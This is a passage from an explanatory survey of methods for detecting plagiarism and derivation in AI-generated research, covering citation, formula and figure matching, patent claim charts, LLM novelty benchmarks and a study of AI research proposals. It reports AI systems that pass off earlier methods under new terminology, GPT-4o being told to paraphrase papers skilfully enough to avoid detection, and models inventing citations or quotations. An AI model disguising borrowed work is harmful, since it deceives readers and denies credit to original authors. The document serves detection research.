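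The 2012 program, by contrast, had a precision of 0.93 on its own data and the highest plagdet of any program, 0.22, but it was useless against paraphrases by language models. No program did well on both sets. Most entrants in PAN's 2014 competition had scored above 0.8, and the organisers could not tell whether the 2025 task was harder or the 2025 programs were simpler.

A program's published score may not hold for a new kind of AI output. A more reliable check is to run the program on a few outputs of that kind whose origins are known, including some that borrow nothing.

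The 2025 data also differ from most real cases because, as Greiner-Petter and colleagues concede, plagiarists do not normally take a finished paper and swap in paragraphs from another. Nearly all the programs found paragraphs written with the simplest prompt most often, and those written when the model was given the preceding text least often. The recall of 0.83 applies to paragraph-by-paragraph paraphrase and would probably be lower for a model that reused only the plan of a method.

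### Comparing the order of citations

Two papers can share citations even if they have no sentence in common. In *Citation Pattern Matching Algorithms for Citation-based Plagiarism Detection*, Gipp and Meuschke (2011) observe that the order of citations often stays similar when someone translates or heavily paraphrases a text. Plagiarists tend to copy the citations along with the argument, and leaving out a well-known work might make reviewers suspicious.

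Suppose two papers on leaking pipes cite the works below in the order shown. A to H are works that both papers cite, and each x or y is a work that only one of them cites.

- Source: A B C x D E F x G H
- Suspicious paper: G H y E D F y A B C

| Measure | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared references | Works that both papers cite, in any order | 8 of 12 different works |
| Longest common citation sequence | The longest series in the same order, with gaps allowed | 3 citations (A B C) |
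| Citation tiles | Unbroken runs of at least two in the same order | 5 citations (A B C and G H) |
| Citation chunks | Groups of neighbouring shared citations, whatever their order | 8 citations in three groups |

The number of shared references is the crudest of these measures, because any two papers on a narrow subject will cite some of the same works. A shared reference is stronger evidence when few papers cite it. If 500 papers cite a textbook and only five cite a certain conference paper, a shared citation of the conference paper counts for much more.

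The longest common sequence works well if the suspicious paper follows the source from beginning to end. Here the author has moved the sections around, so the sequence includes only one of the three groups. Tiles can still match sections that have moved, but they don't match D E F because the author has swapped the first two citations. A change of citation style can also reorder citations, for instance if a journal sorts the works inside each bracket by date.

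Chunks ignore the order inside each group, so they recover all eight citations. They also work when the plagiarist cites a source several times. Under a looser rule, a chunk may contain gaps, and the longest permitted gap grows with the number of shared citations already in the chunk. This can reveal a borrowed passage even if someone has added new references to it, but such loose patterns are also more likely to arise by chance.

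Gipp and Meuschke report a test of citation algorithms on the doctoral thesis of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a former German defence minister, which volunteers had already examined closely for plagiarism. The algorithms found 13 of the 16 sections that contained translated plagiarism, while the text-matching programs found none. The test favoured the citation algorithms because it covered only one author, who had copied citations along with the text.

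In a larger test, Gipp, Meuschke and Breitinger (2014), in *Citation-Based Plagiarism Detection*, compared seven citation measures with two text-matching programs on 185,170 biomedical articles. They took the 30 most similar pairs from each method, which gave 181 different pairs, and had 26 people rate them. Three people, one of them a medical expert, judged each pair. For each type of plagiarism, they then checked how well each method had ranked the ten highest-rated pairs.

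For copied text, the program Encoplot, which compares strings of 16 characters, ranked the earlier article first in all ten cases. Ranking by the longest common citation sequence put it first in nine. For paraphrases, the citation method ranked the earlier article first in eight cases and Encoplot did so in four. For similar structure or ideas, the citation method ranked it first in nine cases and no lower than third in the tenth, while Encoplot ranked it fourth or lower in six of the ten, including one case where it came about 58th.

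Encoplot also returned many pairs of editorials, updated guidelines and similar documents that legitimately reuse stock text. These made up 205 of the 235 pairs the researchers had to examine to collect 30 usable ones. For the citation sequence, they needed to examine only 31.

The comparison somewhat favours citations, because every pair had to share at least one reference to enter the test and seven of the nine methods that supplied pairs were citation measures. The test can't measure recall, since nobody knows how many disguised cases all nine methods missed. The ratings are opinions about how suspicious a pair looks, not findings of plagiarism. The raters agreed least about structure and ideas, with a kappa of 0.59 against 0.73 for copied text (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

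### Comparing formulas

Mathematicians and physicists cite sparingly, but their papers are full of formulas. *Improving Academic Plagiarism Detection for STEM Documents by Analyzing Mathematical Content* (Meuschke, Stange and colleagues, 2019) compares papers by their *identifiers*, the letters that stand for quantities in formulas. Its test collection of 102,524 documents, nearly all from arXiv, included ten papers that journals had retracted for plagiarism, along with their sources.

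One of their measures compares how often each identifier occurs in the two papers:

similarity = 1 − (sum of the differences) / (sum of the larger counts)

Suppose one paper on pipes uses *p* 50 times, *q* 30 times and *t* 20 times, and another uses *p* 40 times, *q* 30 times and *h* 30 times. The differences for each symbol are 10, 0, 20 and 30, which add up to 60. The larger counts for each symbol are 50, 30, 20 and 30, which add up to 130. The similarity is 1 − 60/130, or 0.54.

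Another measure takes order into account. It gives the share of a paper's identifiers that belong to unbroken runs of at least five that also occur in the other paper. A third uses the longest common sequence, as with citations. The program skips pairs of papers that share fewer than 20 identifiers, because identifiers such as *x* and *y* occur in almost every paper.

To find out which scores can arise by chance, the researchers drew a million random pairs of papers, leaving out pairs with a common author or a citation between them. For each measure, they set the threshold at the score of the highest-scoring pair with no recognisable common topic. The thresholds were 0.56 for the identifier counts and 0.15 for the runs. The invented papers on pipes, at 0.54, would be just below the threshold for identifier counts.

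These thresholds separate related papers from unrelated ones, but they don't distinguish borrowing from a shared subject. The random pairs above the threshold had a topic in common and probably involved no copying. Two papers on pipe hydraulics could exceed 0.56 without any copying, because engineers use the same letters in their formulas.

| Evidence | Source among the first 100 candidates | Source ranked first in the detailed comparison |
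|---|---|---|
| Text | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Formulas (runs of identifiers) | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Citations (longest common sequence) | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The three searches missed different papers, and together they found all ten sources. When the researchers compared the retracted papers with the whole collection, without a first search, the formula measure ranked nine sources first, as many as text matching. Faulty data weakened the citation results, because many arXiv papers do not mark citations in a way the program could read. After the researchers corrected the errors by hand, four cases scored about twice the citation threshold.

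Text matching probably did well partly because copied wording is easy to spot, so journals are more likely to catch and retract such papers. In one of the ten cases, the retraction notice named an unattributed mathematical analysis. That paper's text overlap was only 0.13, a level that many editors tolerate. Its scores for identifier counts (0.68) and runs of identifiers (0.21) were above their thresholds, but its score for the longest common sequence was not. Another case had a text score of 0.02 and an identifier score of 0.52, and was below every threshold.

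Meuschke and colleagues then searched the whole collection for unknown cases. They filtered out pairs that shared an author, were linked by a citation that the program recognised, or had little mathematics in common, and ranked the remaining six million or so by runs of identifiers. They read the top ten pairs, which included two retracted papers from the test, one suspicious new case and two false positives. In one false positive, both papers contained long lists of combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*.

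In the other five pairs, the later paper reproduced a long mathematical model and cited it properly, but the program failed to read the citation. These pairs are errors in a search for plagiarism, but correct results if the only question is whether one paper derives from another. Counting them as correct brings the total to seven of ten, or eight with the suspicious case.

That case comes closest to the reuse of an idea. The later paper slightly generalised a model of black hole entropy. It followed the earlier paper's argument, sequence of formulas and many of its remarks, and cited several of the same sources, but did not cite the earlier paper. About 80% of its content was similar, and the full extent of the similarity became clear only when text, formulas and citations were compared together. The earlier paper's author called it plagiarism, and the journal was still examining the matter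 when the study appeared.

### Comparing figures

Meuschke, Gondek and colleagues (2018), in *An Adaptive Image-based Plagiarism Detection Approach*, tested whether reused figures can reveal a source. They chose 15 reused images from VroniPlag, a German volunteer project that documents plagiarism, mostly in doctoral theses. They mixed the originals into a collection of 4,500 images from biomedical articles and searched the collection with each reused image.

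Their program combines four methods. The first reduces each image to a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Two others read the text inside the image, and one of these also considers each letter's position. The last records each bar's height in a bar chart as a fraction of the tallest. Bars of 80, 40 and 20 give 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and so does a redrawn chart with bars of 60, 30 and 15.

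The program reports a match only if it stands out from the rest of the collection. Suppose the closest image is at a distance of 20 and the next at 60. The gap of 40 is twice the first distance, so the ratio *r* is 2. The program converts this ratio into a score of *r*/(1 + *r*), or 0.67, and treats scores above 0.5 as suspicious. If ten or more images are equally close, the program reports nothing, because the picture is probably a logo or another common image.

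It found 11 of the 15 originals, a recall of 0.73, and reported no wrong images, so its precision was 1. The image codes worked for six of the nine figures that the plagiarists had altered little or not at all. They did worse on the six more heavily altered figures, but comparing the text inside the images identified five of them. Labels tend to stay the same when someone redraws a diagram, just as technical terms do in a paraphrase. Comparing bar heights gave the only bar chart in the test its highest score, 0.92, although the plagiarist had rotated and slightly changed the chart.

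The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, because all 15 test images had a source in the collection and the researchers never tested whether the program would wrongly flag an original figure. Meuschke and colleagues also warn that in a much larger collection, unrelated images may score as so similar to the submitted one that true matches no longer stand out. Lowering the threshold to catch the true matches would then produce false positives.

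### What a model leaves in place

The citation, formula and figure tests all used papers by human authors. Language models change different things than people do when they reword text, so each kind of evidence has a different value for AI outputs.

Citation comparison loses the most value when the text comes from an AI. A person who copies an argument tends to copy its footnotes, but a model that writes from what it learned in training has no bibliography to copy. It may leave the references out or, as Mossel noted, invent them. The absence of shared citations is therefore weak evidence of where an AI output came from. If an output cites several rarely cited works in the same order as an earlier paper, the match is still informative. Such a match is most likely when the model had the source in its prompt or fetched it during the task.

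Formulas and numbers survive rewording better. Greiner-Petter and colleagues noticed that a simple request to paraphrase changed technical texts too little, especially those with formulas, so they wrote a stronger prompt. In *Project Alexandria*, Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025) had language models turn scientific texts into lists of facts without the original wording. Models that saw only these lists could still answer most questions about the originals, and the researchers estimate that the lists kept about 95% of the factual knowledge. In their sample, the list for an abstract about the Moon's orbit still gives the Moon's closest distance to Earth as 259,000 km.

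The models in that experiment had instructions to preserve the facts, but a model that applies a borrowed method to new data will produce new numbers. Numbers are also weak search terms, as the number-matching baseline at PAN 2026 showed. They are more useful after the search, for comparing an output with one candidate, especially if both contain the same unusual constant.

Someone can copy a formula and change its letters. In one of the retracted papers, the author renamed some identifiers of a model from nuclear physics. The score for runs of identifiers dropped to 0.63, which was still far above the threshold. A language model could easily rename all of them, and a program that compares letters would then find nothing. One remedy is to number the identifiers in each formula in order of first appearance, so that *d* = *p* − *q* and *u* = *h* − *m* both become 1 = 2 − 3. Very short formulas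 would then match by accident, so the investigator would have to compare longer formulas or a whole sequence of them.

Comparing figures helps only if the output contains any. A bar chart that a model draws from borrowed data will probably differ from the original in colour and layout, so the image codes won't match, but the relative heights of the bars will stay the same.

For an AI output, the most durable evidence is probably the kind found in the black hole case, where the same steps and formulas appeared in the same order. Greiner-Petter and colleagues likewise expect passage matching to become less useful, and expect that detectors will have to compare the structure of texts and their chains of reasoning.

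## Comparing inventions feature by feature, as patent examiners do

Patent examiners have long compared the steps of inventions with little attention to how the texts phrase them. An examiner starts from a *claim*, the sentence in a patent application that defines the invention. The examiner splits the claim into *features* (its components, steps or properties), looks for each one in an earlier document, and records the findings in a *claim chart*, a table showing where the document discloses each feature.

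A claim lacks *novelty* if a single earlier document discloses every feature. If one feature is missing, the claim is new over that document, and the examiner may not fill the gap from a second one. The document must also connect the features in the way the claim requires. A handbook that describes underwater microphones in chapter 2 and night-time pressure readings in chapter 9 does not disclose a method that combines the two. The document's wording can differ from the claim's, and under the US examiners' manual, which BlueIron IP reproduces in part, "identity of terminology is not required".

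Features can also be implicit. Under *Implicit features or well-known equivalents*, part of the European Patent Office's guidelines, examiners count as disclosed whatever a specialist can derive "directly and unambiguously" from a document. If a document describes a rubber part that clearly has to stretch, a later claim to an elastic part is not new, even if the document never mentions elasticity. But examiners may not read well-known substitutes into a document. If the document describes only a rubber band, a claim to a steel spring is new, and examiners assess separately whether the swap was obvious.

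### A chart for an invented method

Suppose an AI system proposes this method for training an image classifier when some of the labels are wrong:

1. Train several neural networks on the same labelled images.
2. Select the images on which the networks disagree.
3. Have an expert check the labels of the selected images.
4. Train a final network, counting each checked image three times.

An investigator finds two earlier papers, also made up for this example. In Paper A, the researchers train five networks on X-rays, have a radiologist check every X-ray on which the networks disagree, and train the final network on all the X-rays, weighted equally. In Paper B, volunteers label bird photographs and an ornithologist checks a random tenth of them. The researchers then train one network, counting each checked photograph three times because its label is more reliable.

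| Feature | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Several networks | Yes: five networks | No: only one network |
| 2. Selection by disagreement | Yes: X-rays on which the networks disagree | No: a random tenth |
| 3. Expert checks the selected images | Yes: the radiologist | No: an expert checks images, but not ones selected by disagreement |
| 4. Checked images count three times | No: all X-rays count equally | Yes |

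The method is new over both papers because Paper A lacks feature 4 and Paper B lacks the other three. Together the papers contain all four features, but that doesn't affect novelty.

### How the wording changes the verdict

The verdict depends on how broadly the claim describes each feature. The next table rewords the claim but keeps the same two papers.

| Change to the claim | Verdict on novelty |
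|---|---|
| Feature 4 becomes "train a final network on the images with their checked labels" | Not new, because Paper A discloses all four features |
| Features 1 and 2 become "select some of the images" | Not new, because a random tenth is a selection and Paper B discloses the rest |
| Feature 1 becomes "train one convolutional network and one transformer" (two different network designs) | New over both papers, with two features now missing from Paper A |

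A specific disclosure takes away the novelty of a general claim, but a general one does not take away the novelty of a specific claim. For example, Paper A's use of five networks discloses "several networks", but a paper that mentioned only "several networks" would not disclose the use of exactly five.

A patent applicant writes the claims and usually narrows them when the examiner objects. AI outputs rarely come with claims, so the investigator has to write the list of features, and the wording can decide the result. If the accuser reduces the method to "train networks and have people check labels", hundreds of papers will match every feature. If the defender lists every incidental detail, something will always be missing. Investigators can guard against both problems by writing the features from the output alone, before they open the suspected source. They can also fill in the same chart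 for a few papers that nobody suspects. If those papers match every feature too, the features are too broad to point to any one source.

### Combining documents

A novel claim can still be rejected as *obvious*. EPO training material describes an obvious invention as one that "does not go beyond the normal progress of technology". To judge obviousness, the examiner may combine several earlier documents and compare the claim with what a person of ordinary skill in the field would have done with them.

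Even after finding every feature of a claim in earlier work, an examiner must show more before rejecting it as a mere combination of known elements. According to *Examples of Basic Requirements of a Prima Facie Case of Obviousness* (2024), from the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual, a skilled person must have been able to combine the elements by known methods, without changing what each one does, and to predict the result. The examiner must also explain the conclusion, because calling the combination "common sense" is not enough.

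One case in the manual concerned a method of spraying meat with an antibacterial solution. One earlier document disclosed every feature except spraying at a pressure of at least 50 pounds per square inch. Another recommended 20 to 150 pounds per square inch for a different antibacterial agent. The appeals court saw an apparent reason to combine the two, since higher pressure brings more solution into contact with the bacteria and washes more of them off.

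The invented method resembles this case. Paper B explains that checked images should count more because their labels are more reliable, and the radiologist in Paper A produces such labels. An examiner would probably call the combination obvious.

The reason for combining documents need not appear in the documents themselves. An older version of the US manual, reproduced on WikiLawSchool's *MPEP 2142*, required a suggestion or motivation to combine, either in the documents or in the general knowledge of the field. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court rejected a rigid version of that test. The case concerned an adjustable pedal with a sensor, and earlier documents had described adjustable pedals and sensors separately (USPTO, 2019). Examiners may now rely on inferences that a skilled person would draw, provided they explain their reasoning.

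Even a combination of very familiar elements can be patentable if nobody had a reason to combine them. Coated tablets of the stomach drug omeprazole were already known, and drug makers had the technical ability to add a second coating underneath the first. But nobody had recognised that the existing coating was degrading the drug, so nobody had a reason to pay for an extra layer, and the court upheld the patent.

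Earlier documents can also discourage a combination. In a case about Crocs shoes, these documents described foam as a poor material for heel straps because it stretches and is uncomfortable. The foam strap also had an unexpected benefit, since friction against the foam shoe held it in place away from the heel. The court ruled that the claims would not have been obvious even if earlier documents had disclosed every element.

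Under the European Patent Office's version of this requirement, the *could-would approach*, something must have prompted a skilled person to modify the earlier invention in the expectation of some improvement. It is not enough that they could have modified it. Suppose Paper A had also reported that the disputed X-rays were mostly blurred, and that giving them extra weight made the final network worse. A skilled person could still have added Paper B's weighting, but would have had good reason not to.

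### Hindsight

A solution looks easy to reach in hindsight. EPO's *"Ex post facto" analysis* warns examiners that a series of apparently simple steps can often connect a new idea to something already known. It adds that the examiner's search makes this worse, because whoever chose the documents already knew the invention. In the example, the investigator looked for Paper B only because feature 4 was missing from Paper A. A researcher reading Paper A when it appeared would not have had that reason to look for Paper B.

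EPO's *Ex post facto analysis* (2019) notes that the office's appeal boards consider hindsight especially dangerous for combinations of known elements and for solutions that seem simple. Examiners try to counter it by reconstructing what a skilled person knew before the application and which problems that person would have noticed. The omeprazole case depended on this, because the second coating looks obvious only to someone who already knows about the damage done by the first.

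An investigator of an AI output can make the same mistake, and better search tools make it easier. Given a method with four steps and a collection of 100,000 papers, a search will often turn up some paper for each step, but this does not show that the model assembled its method from those four papers. The obviousness test also helps in judging a match with a single paper. A shared step is weak evidence of derivation if most competent researchers would have taken it, and much stronger evidence if specialists had reason to avoid it.

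### How well language models judge novelty

Patent offices publish their examiners' reasoning, which gives researchers thousands of expert judgements on which to test language models. Ikoma and Mitamura (2025), in *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, built a dataset from 3,975 US computing applications that examiners had at first rejected for lack of novelty. About half the examples use the rejected claim, and the rest use the version that the applicant had narrowed until the office granted the patent. In the main test, a model received a claim and the paragraphs that the examiner had cited from an earlier document, and had to determine whether those paragraphs disclosed every element of the claim.

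The best result was 62.4% correct, where guessing would give about 50%. It came from Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, which was shown two worked examples and told to explain its analysis first. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 72.9% when the researchers gave it the claim without the cited paragraphs. It could not have been judging novelty, because it had nothing to compare the claim with.

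A claim's length is a clue to the right answer, because applicants overcome objections by adding limitations. In the training data, the narrowed claims averaged 216 words and the original ones 112. Ikoma and Mitamura evened out the lengths in the training data but did not change the 398 test claims. One of the two researchers also judged 20 test examples with this clue removed, and got 13 right from the claim alone and 12 with the cited paragraphs. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the paragraphs are hard to judge without the drawings and the full description, which real examiners have.

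Llama 3 mostly erred by labelling old claims as new. It labelled 311 of 391 claims new, although only about half were, and it identified just 33% of the claims that were not new. When it did label a claim not new, it was right 81% of the time. The researchers read 20 of its explanations and found no invented content, but six of the verdicts were wrong, and in all six the model had labelled an old claim new.

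In three of those six, the model missed something the earlier text implied but did not state. One claim required a memory unit to create and store parity, extra data used to detect errors. The earlier text described only a transfer of data to a register, which the researchers took to imply the parity step. The model also had trouble relating general terms to specific ones. An examiner had accepted a "speculative instruction prefix" as an example of the claim's "latent modification instruction", but the model did not connect the two. Its verdict on that claim was still correct, because the narrowed version was new. A model that compares an AI output with a suspected source will probably make similar mistakes, since a paraphrase often replaces a specific term with a general one.

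A single verdict for each claim does not show whether a model filled in the chart correctly. Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Novel and Why?*, therefore built FiNE-Patents, which also tests each row. It contains 3,658 first claims from 3,163 European applications in fields such as computing and speech processing. Half are as first filed, which the examiner found not to be new, and half are the versions the office later granted.

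The answers come from the examiners' search opinions, which cite passages of the earlier document feature by feature. A claim has 6.2 features on average, and the earlier document is about 11,700 words long. The search reports are shorter and easier to process, but they lump claims together and cite broad ranges of paragraphs, so only 19% of the passages they cite also appear in the opinions.

The models had to find the passages that disclose each feature of a claim, identify the features that make the claim new, and decide whether the claim as a whole is new. The table compares an embedding-based program with Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model that examined each claim either in one pass or one feature at a time. Scores are percentages.

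| Task | Embeddings | Qwen3.5, one pass | Qwen3.5, feature by feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the passages for each feature (F1) | 10.6 | 19.2 | 20.9 |
| Identifying the new features (F1) | 13.5 | 44.7 | 59.7 |
| Deciding whether the claim is new (accuracy) | not run | 69.1 | 63.3 |

Working feature by feature, Qwen3.5 found 39% of the passages that examiners had cited, and examiners had cited 17% of the passages it returned. The 17% understates its accuracy, because examiners do not cite every passage that discloses a feature. Knappich and colleagues also calculated a score that gives partial credit for shared wording. Qwen3.5 scored 44.1, compared with 22.4 for passages chosen at random.

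For the second task, the researchers treated the text applicants added between filing and grant as the new part of the claim. This is a reasonable proxy, though applicants sometimes add words for other reasons, such as clarity. Qwen3.5 recovered 82% of the added text, but only 54% of what it marked as new had been added. Working through the features separately mattered more here than model size. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that took this approach scored 53.7, higher than the much larger Qwen3.5 scored in a single pass.

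Yet the same procedure made the overall verdicts worse. The smaller model called 88.5% of the claims new, and Qwen3.5 only 30.2%, when the true share was about half. Errors accumulating across the chart could explain the smaller model's bias. Suppose an earlier document discloses all six features of a claim, and a model judges each feature correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will find all six only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time, and otherwise report the claim as new. Qwen3.5 erred in the opposite direction, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Giving the smaller model the examiner's own passages barely changed its accuracy (61.6% against 61.5%). The main difficulty is apparently judging whether a passage discloses a feature, rather than finding the right passage.

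Knappich and colleagues searched more thoroughly for shortcuts than Ikoma and Mitamura. They balanced the lengths of the claims and removed the reference numbers that point to parts of a drawing. Granted claims had averaged 12.1 of these numbers and original claims 0.3. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the claims alone. It was right 75.2% of the time, more often than any model that read the earlier document. A simpler classifier revealed some of the remaining clues, such as the amount of punctuation and the word "wherein", which applicants use to narrow a claim.

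To see whether the larger models relied on the same clues, the researchers collected 278 test claims that BERT had misjudged. On these, the simpler classifier's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 36.3%, while that of Qwen3.5 in one pass fell only from 69.1% to 65.1%. When the researchers withheld the earlier document from the smaller Qwen3 model, its accuracy dropped from 61.4% to 53.7%. Both results suggest that the models were comparing the texts, though not very well. Nobody has measured how often human experts would agree on these tasks, so it is unclear how close to 100% any program could come.

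Anyone testing a detector of derived AI outputs should include a similar control, in which the detector is given the outputs without their possible sources. If it still performs well, the derived outputs differ from the others in length or style, and the test provides little evidence that the detector can compare ideas.

### From patents to research papers

Research papers have no claims, but most list their contributions. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses these lists to check papers automatically. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracts up to three contributions from each paper, with a quotation for each, and leaves out results that consist only of performance figures. It then writes search queries in general technical terms, avoiding names coined in the paper, since earlier work could not contain them.

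An academic search engine runs the queries, and the system removes papers that appeared after the one being examined. It keeps up to ten candidates per contribution and up to 50 more on the paper's general topic. In one example, this reduced 2,328 search results to 73 papers. For each contribution, the model then reads the full text of the paper alongside one candidate at a time and decides whether the candidate can refute the claim to be first, cannot refute it, or leaves the matter unclear.

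For a refutation, the model must quote matching passages from both papers. Because language models sometimes invent quotations, a separate program looks for each quotation in the paper it supposedly comes from. The program breaks the quotation into pieces and counts a piece as found if at least 60% of its words match. It then computes

confidence = 0.7 × *c* + 0.3 × *h*

where *c* is the average share of matching words in the pieces it found, and *h* is the share of pieces it found. If the matches lie far apart in the paper, it halves the result. It accepts a quotation whose confidence exceeds 0.6.

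Suppose the program finds three of four pieces, and on average 90% of their words match. The confidence is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.86, and the quotation passes. If the three matches were scattered across the paper, the confidence would be 0.43 and the quotation would fail. Even a perfect match scores only 0.5 when scattered, so the model cannot combine distant sentences into a quotation that passes. If no quotation passes, the system changes the verdict to "cannot refute". Zhang and colleagues accept that the system will miss some earlier work, because they consider a false refutation more harmful to authors than a missed one.

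The check shows only that a passage roughly like the quotation exists, and an examiner needs more than that. A quotation in which 70% of the words in every piece match scores 0.79, so one that omits the word "not" could easily pass. The program also does not test whether the passage discloses the contribution. A person has to read both quotations in context, and Zhang and colleagues ask users to do this before acting on any refutation.

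The comparison is also coarser than a claim chart. The model judges each contribution as a whole and looks for substantially similar ideas, so it may overlook a single distinguishing step. If the overlap is partial, the verdict is "cannot refute" with a short explanation, whereas a chart would record exactly which steps the two papers share. "Cannot refute" means only that the search found no conflicting paper. The system cannot reliably compare formulas, and it ignores figures and pseudocode, although these can contain the substance of a technical paper. It has produced reports on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but when Zhang and colleagues described it, they had not yet measured its accuracy against expert judgements.

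### What a complete chart proves

A complete chart, like any match with the prior art, proves that an idea was already public, so examiners refuse the patent even if the inventor copied nothing. Neither the chart nor a refutation by OpenNovelty proves that the idea was derived from the earlier work.

A gap in the chart also doesn't show that an output is independent of the source. The invented training method is new over Paper A because of feature 4, yet a model could have taken the first three steps directly from Paper A and added the fourth. Many derived works are like this, because people who build on an idea usually change something. The paper on black hole entropy generalised its predecessor slightly, which might have been enough to make a patent claim new.

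A chart also covers only public documents. The drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge typed into Codex were unpublished, so an examiner's search would not have found them, even though an output could derive from them. Patent law has separate proceedings for complaints that an applicant took an invention from someone else, and these require evidence of how the idea passed from one person to the other.

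## Asking experts to find the source of an AI research proposal

A search program can find a source only if it is in the program's collection, and a claim chart can be drawn up only after someone has found the source. A specialist can sometimes recognise the source without searching, because the proposal reminds them of a paper they have read. Gupta and Pruthi relied on this ability when they asked 13 researchers to read AI-written research proposals and papers, presume that each one was plagiarised, and look for the source.

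In earlier studies, experts rated AI ideas without suspecting plagiarism. In the most thorough of these, by Si and colleagues in 2024, they rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi thought that reviewers who are not looking for a source would usually miss it.

### How the study worked

The 50 documents came from two AI systems. Si and colleagues had built one of them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and published its code. Gupta and Pruthi used the code to generate 36 new proposals on twelve topics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They added four example proposals that Si and colleagues had released, and ten papers that the developers of The AI Scientist, a system that conducts research and writes it up, had showcased.

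The proposal system first fetches papers on the topic. The model then writes 500 short ideas, and the system removes near-duplicates by comparing their embeddings, which leaves about 138 per topic. The system expands these into full proposals and ranks them in a five-round tournament. Finally, it checks each proposal for plagiarism. The model searches the academic search engine Semantic Scholar until it has 100 papers or has searched ten times, then compares the proposal with each of the ten most similar papers. This check discards only about 1% of the proposals.

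Twelve experts each received five new proposals in their own specialty and chose three to evaluate. One of them and a thirteenth expert evaluated the 14 example documents. The experts could consider only papers available by April 2024, when the model's training data ended. They scored each document from 1 to 5 and often spent more than an hour on one.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Of these, the source's author replied |
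|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The whole method corresponds one-to-one to methods in one or two earlier papers | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | A significant part of the method is a mixture of two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | The method resembles existing ones, but does not match a few papers exactly | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 | 0 |

A score of 5 is like a patent claim chart in which one or two papers fill every row, while a score of 4 is closer to an obviousness rejection based on several documents.

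Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. Whenever an expert gave one of these scores, they emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score according to the reply. The table gives the adjusted scores. Source authors confirmed a 4 or 5 for twelve documents, or 24%. Another six had a 4 or 5 but their source authors could not be reached, and including them brings the share to 36%.

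### A matrix under another name

One of the proposals that Si and colleagues released describes Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification, a method for estimating how much to trust a language model's answer. Gupta and Pruthi matched the method part by part with an earlier paper, *Generating with Confidence*.

| Step | *Generating with Confidence* | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask the model the same question several times | Have the model reason through the same problem several times |
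| 2 | Score the similarity of each pair of answers | Score how well each pair of reasoning paths agrees |
| 3 | Put the scores in a "weighted adjacency matrix" | Build a "resonance graph" from the scores |
| 4 | Calculate the uncertainty from the matrix | Calculate the uncertainty from the graph |

The two texts describe the third step differently, but it is mathematically the same. Suppose a model gives three answers. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others. A weighted adjacency matrix is a table with a row and a column for each answer and these scores in the cells. A graph shows each answer as a point and puts the same scores on the lines between the points. Both contain the same information, so the average similarity is 0.43 either way, which suggests that the model is unsure.

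Rare technical terms often survived the rewriting at PAN 2026, but this proposal replaced the most telling one with a coined term. It kept "uncertainty quantification", but that is the name of a whole research field, so a word search for it would return a great many papers.

The first two steps are weak evidence on their own, since several other methods also question a model repeatedly and compare its answers. The match is persuasive because the proposal also combines the comparisons in the same way and uses the result for the same purpose.

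### How many accusations the source authors rejected

Gupta and Pruthi contacted source authors only if an expert had scored a document 4 or 5, so all 18 documents that received a reply must have started with one of these scores. Twelve kept a 4 or 5, and six dropped to 3 or 2. The source authors therefore rejected a third of the accusations they assessed. The sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 56%. Including the six documents without a reply, the experts had at first accused 24 of the 50.

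The experts' precision, the share of their accusations that were upheld, was 12 out of 18, or 67%. Four of the six documents with rejected accusations still received a final score of 3, which means a fair resemblance to existing methods.

The false-positive rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how many documents were not derivative. If the six rejected cases and all 26 documents that the experts initially scored 3 or lower were not derivative, the experts would have wrongly flagged 6 of 32 documents, or 19%. But nobody asked other authors to check those 26 documents. If the experts missed sources for some of them, both the false-positive rate and the true share of derivative documents would be higher.

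In the paper's public reviews, one reviewer asked how often the source authors had changed a score. Gupta and Pruthi answered that the source authors had lowered it by one point in 33.3% of cases (six of the 18 documents) and by two or more points in 22.2% (four documents).

If no source author raised a score, most of the original scores can be worked out. The seven documents that ended with a 5 must have started with one. Eight scores did not change, so only one of the five final 4s started as a 4, and the other four came down from 5. Between 13 and 15 of the 18 accusations therefore started as 5s, and 11 of them ended as 4s or 5s. The other three to five started as 4s, and only one of those stayed a 4.

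The numbers are small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. To give a 5, an expert has to name one or two papers that contain the whole method, and the author of such a paper can check the match step by step. A 4 relies on combining several papers, and it is easy in hindsight to assemble a set that covers a method.

This also casts doubt on the figure of 36%. Four of the six unconfirmed accusations were 4s. If the missing authors had accepted the six at the same two-thirds rate as the others, the total would be 16 documents, or 32%. It would be lower if they had rejected most of the 4s.

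These counts come from the February 2025 first version of the paper. Gupta and Pruthi report the same 24% in the abstract of the version published that July in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They add that a further 32% of the ideas partially overlap with earlier work, which matches the 16 documents with a score of 3.

### Software and deliberate disguise

Twelve confirmed cases are too few to test a detector, so Gupta and Pruthi created more. They took 40 papers on each of the twelve topics and had GPT-4o turn each paper into a new proposal, telling it to paraphrase skilfully enough to avoid detection. They had to use GPT-4o because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to plagiarise. This gave them 480 proposals, each with one known source.

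GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first received each proposal together with its source, and they recognised the copying about 89% of the time. They then had to find the source themselves through Semantic Scholar, with up to five rounds of searching and 50 papers. In this test, one model detected the copying in 51.3% of the proposals and the other in 68.5%.

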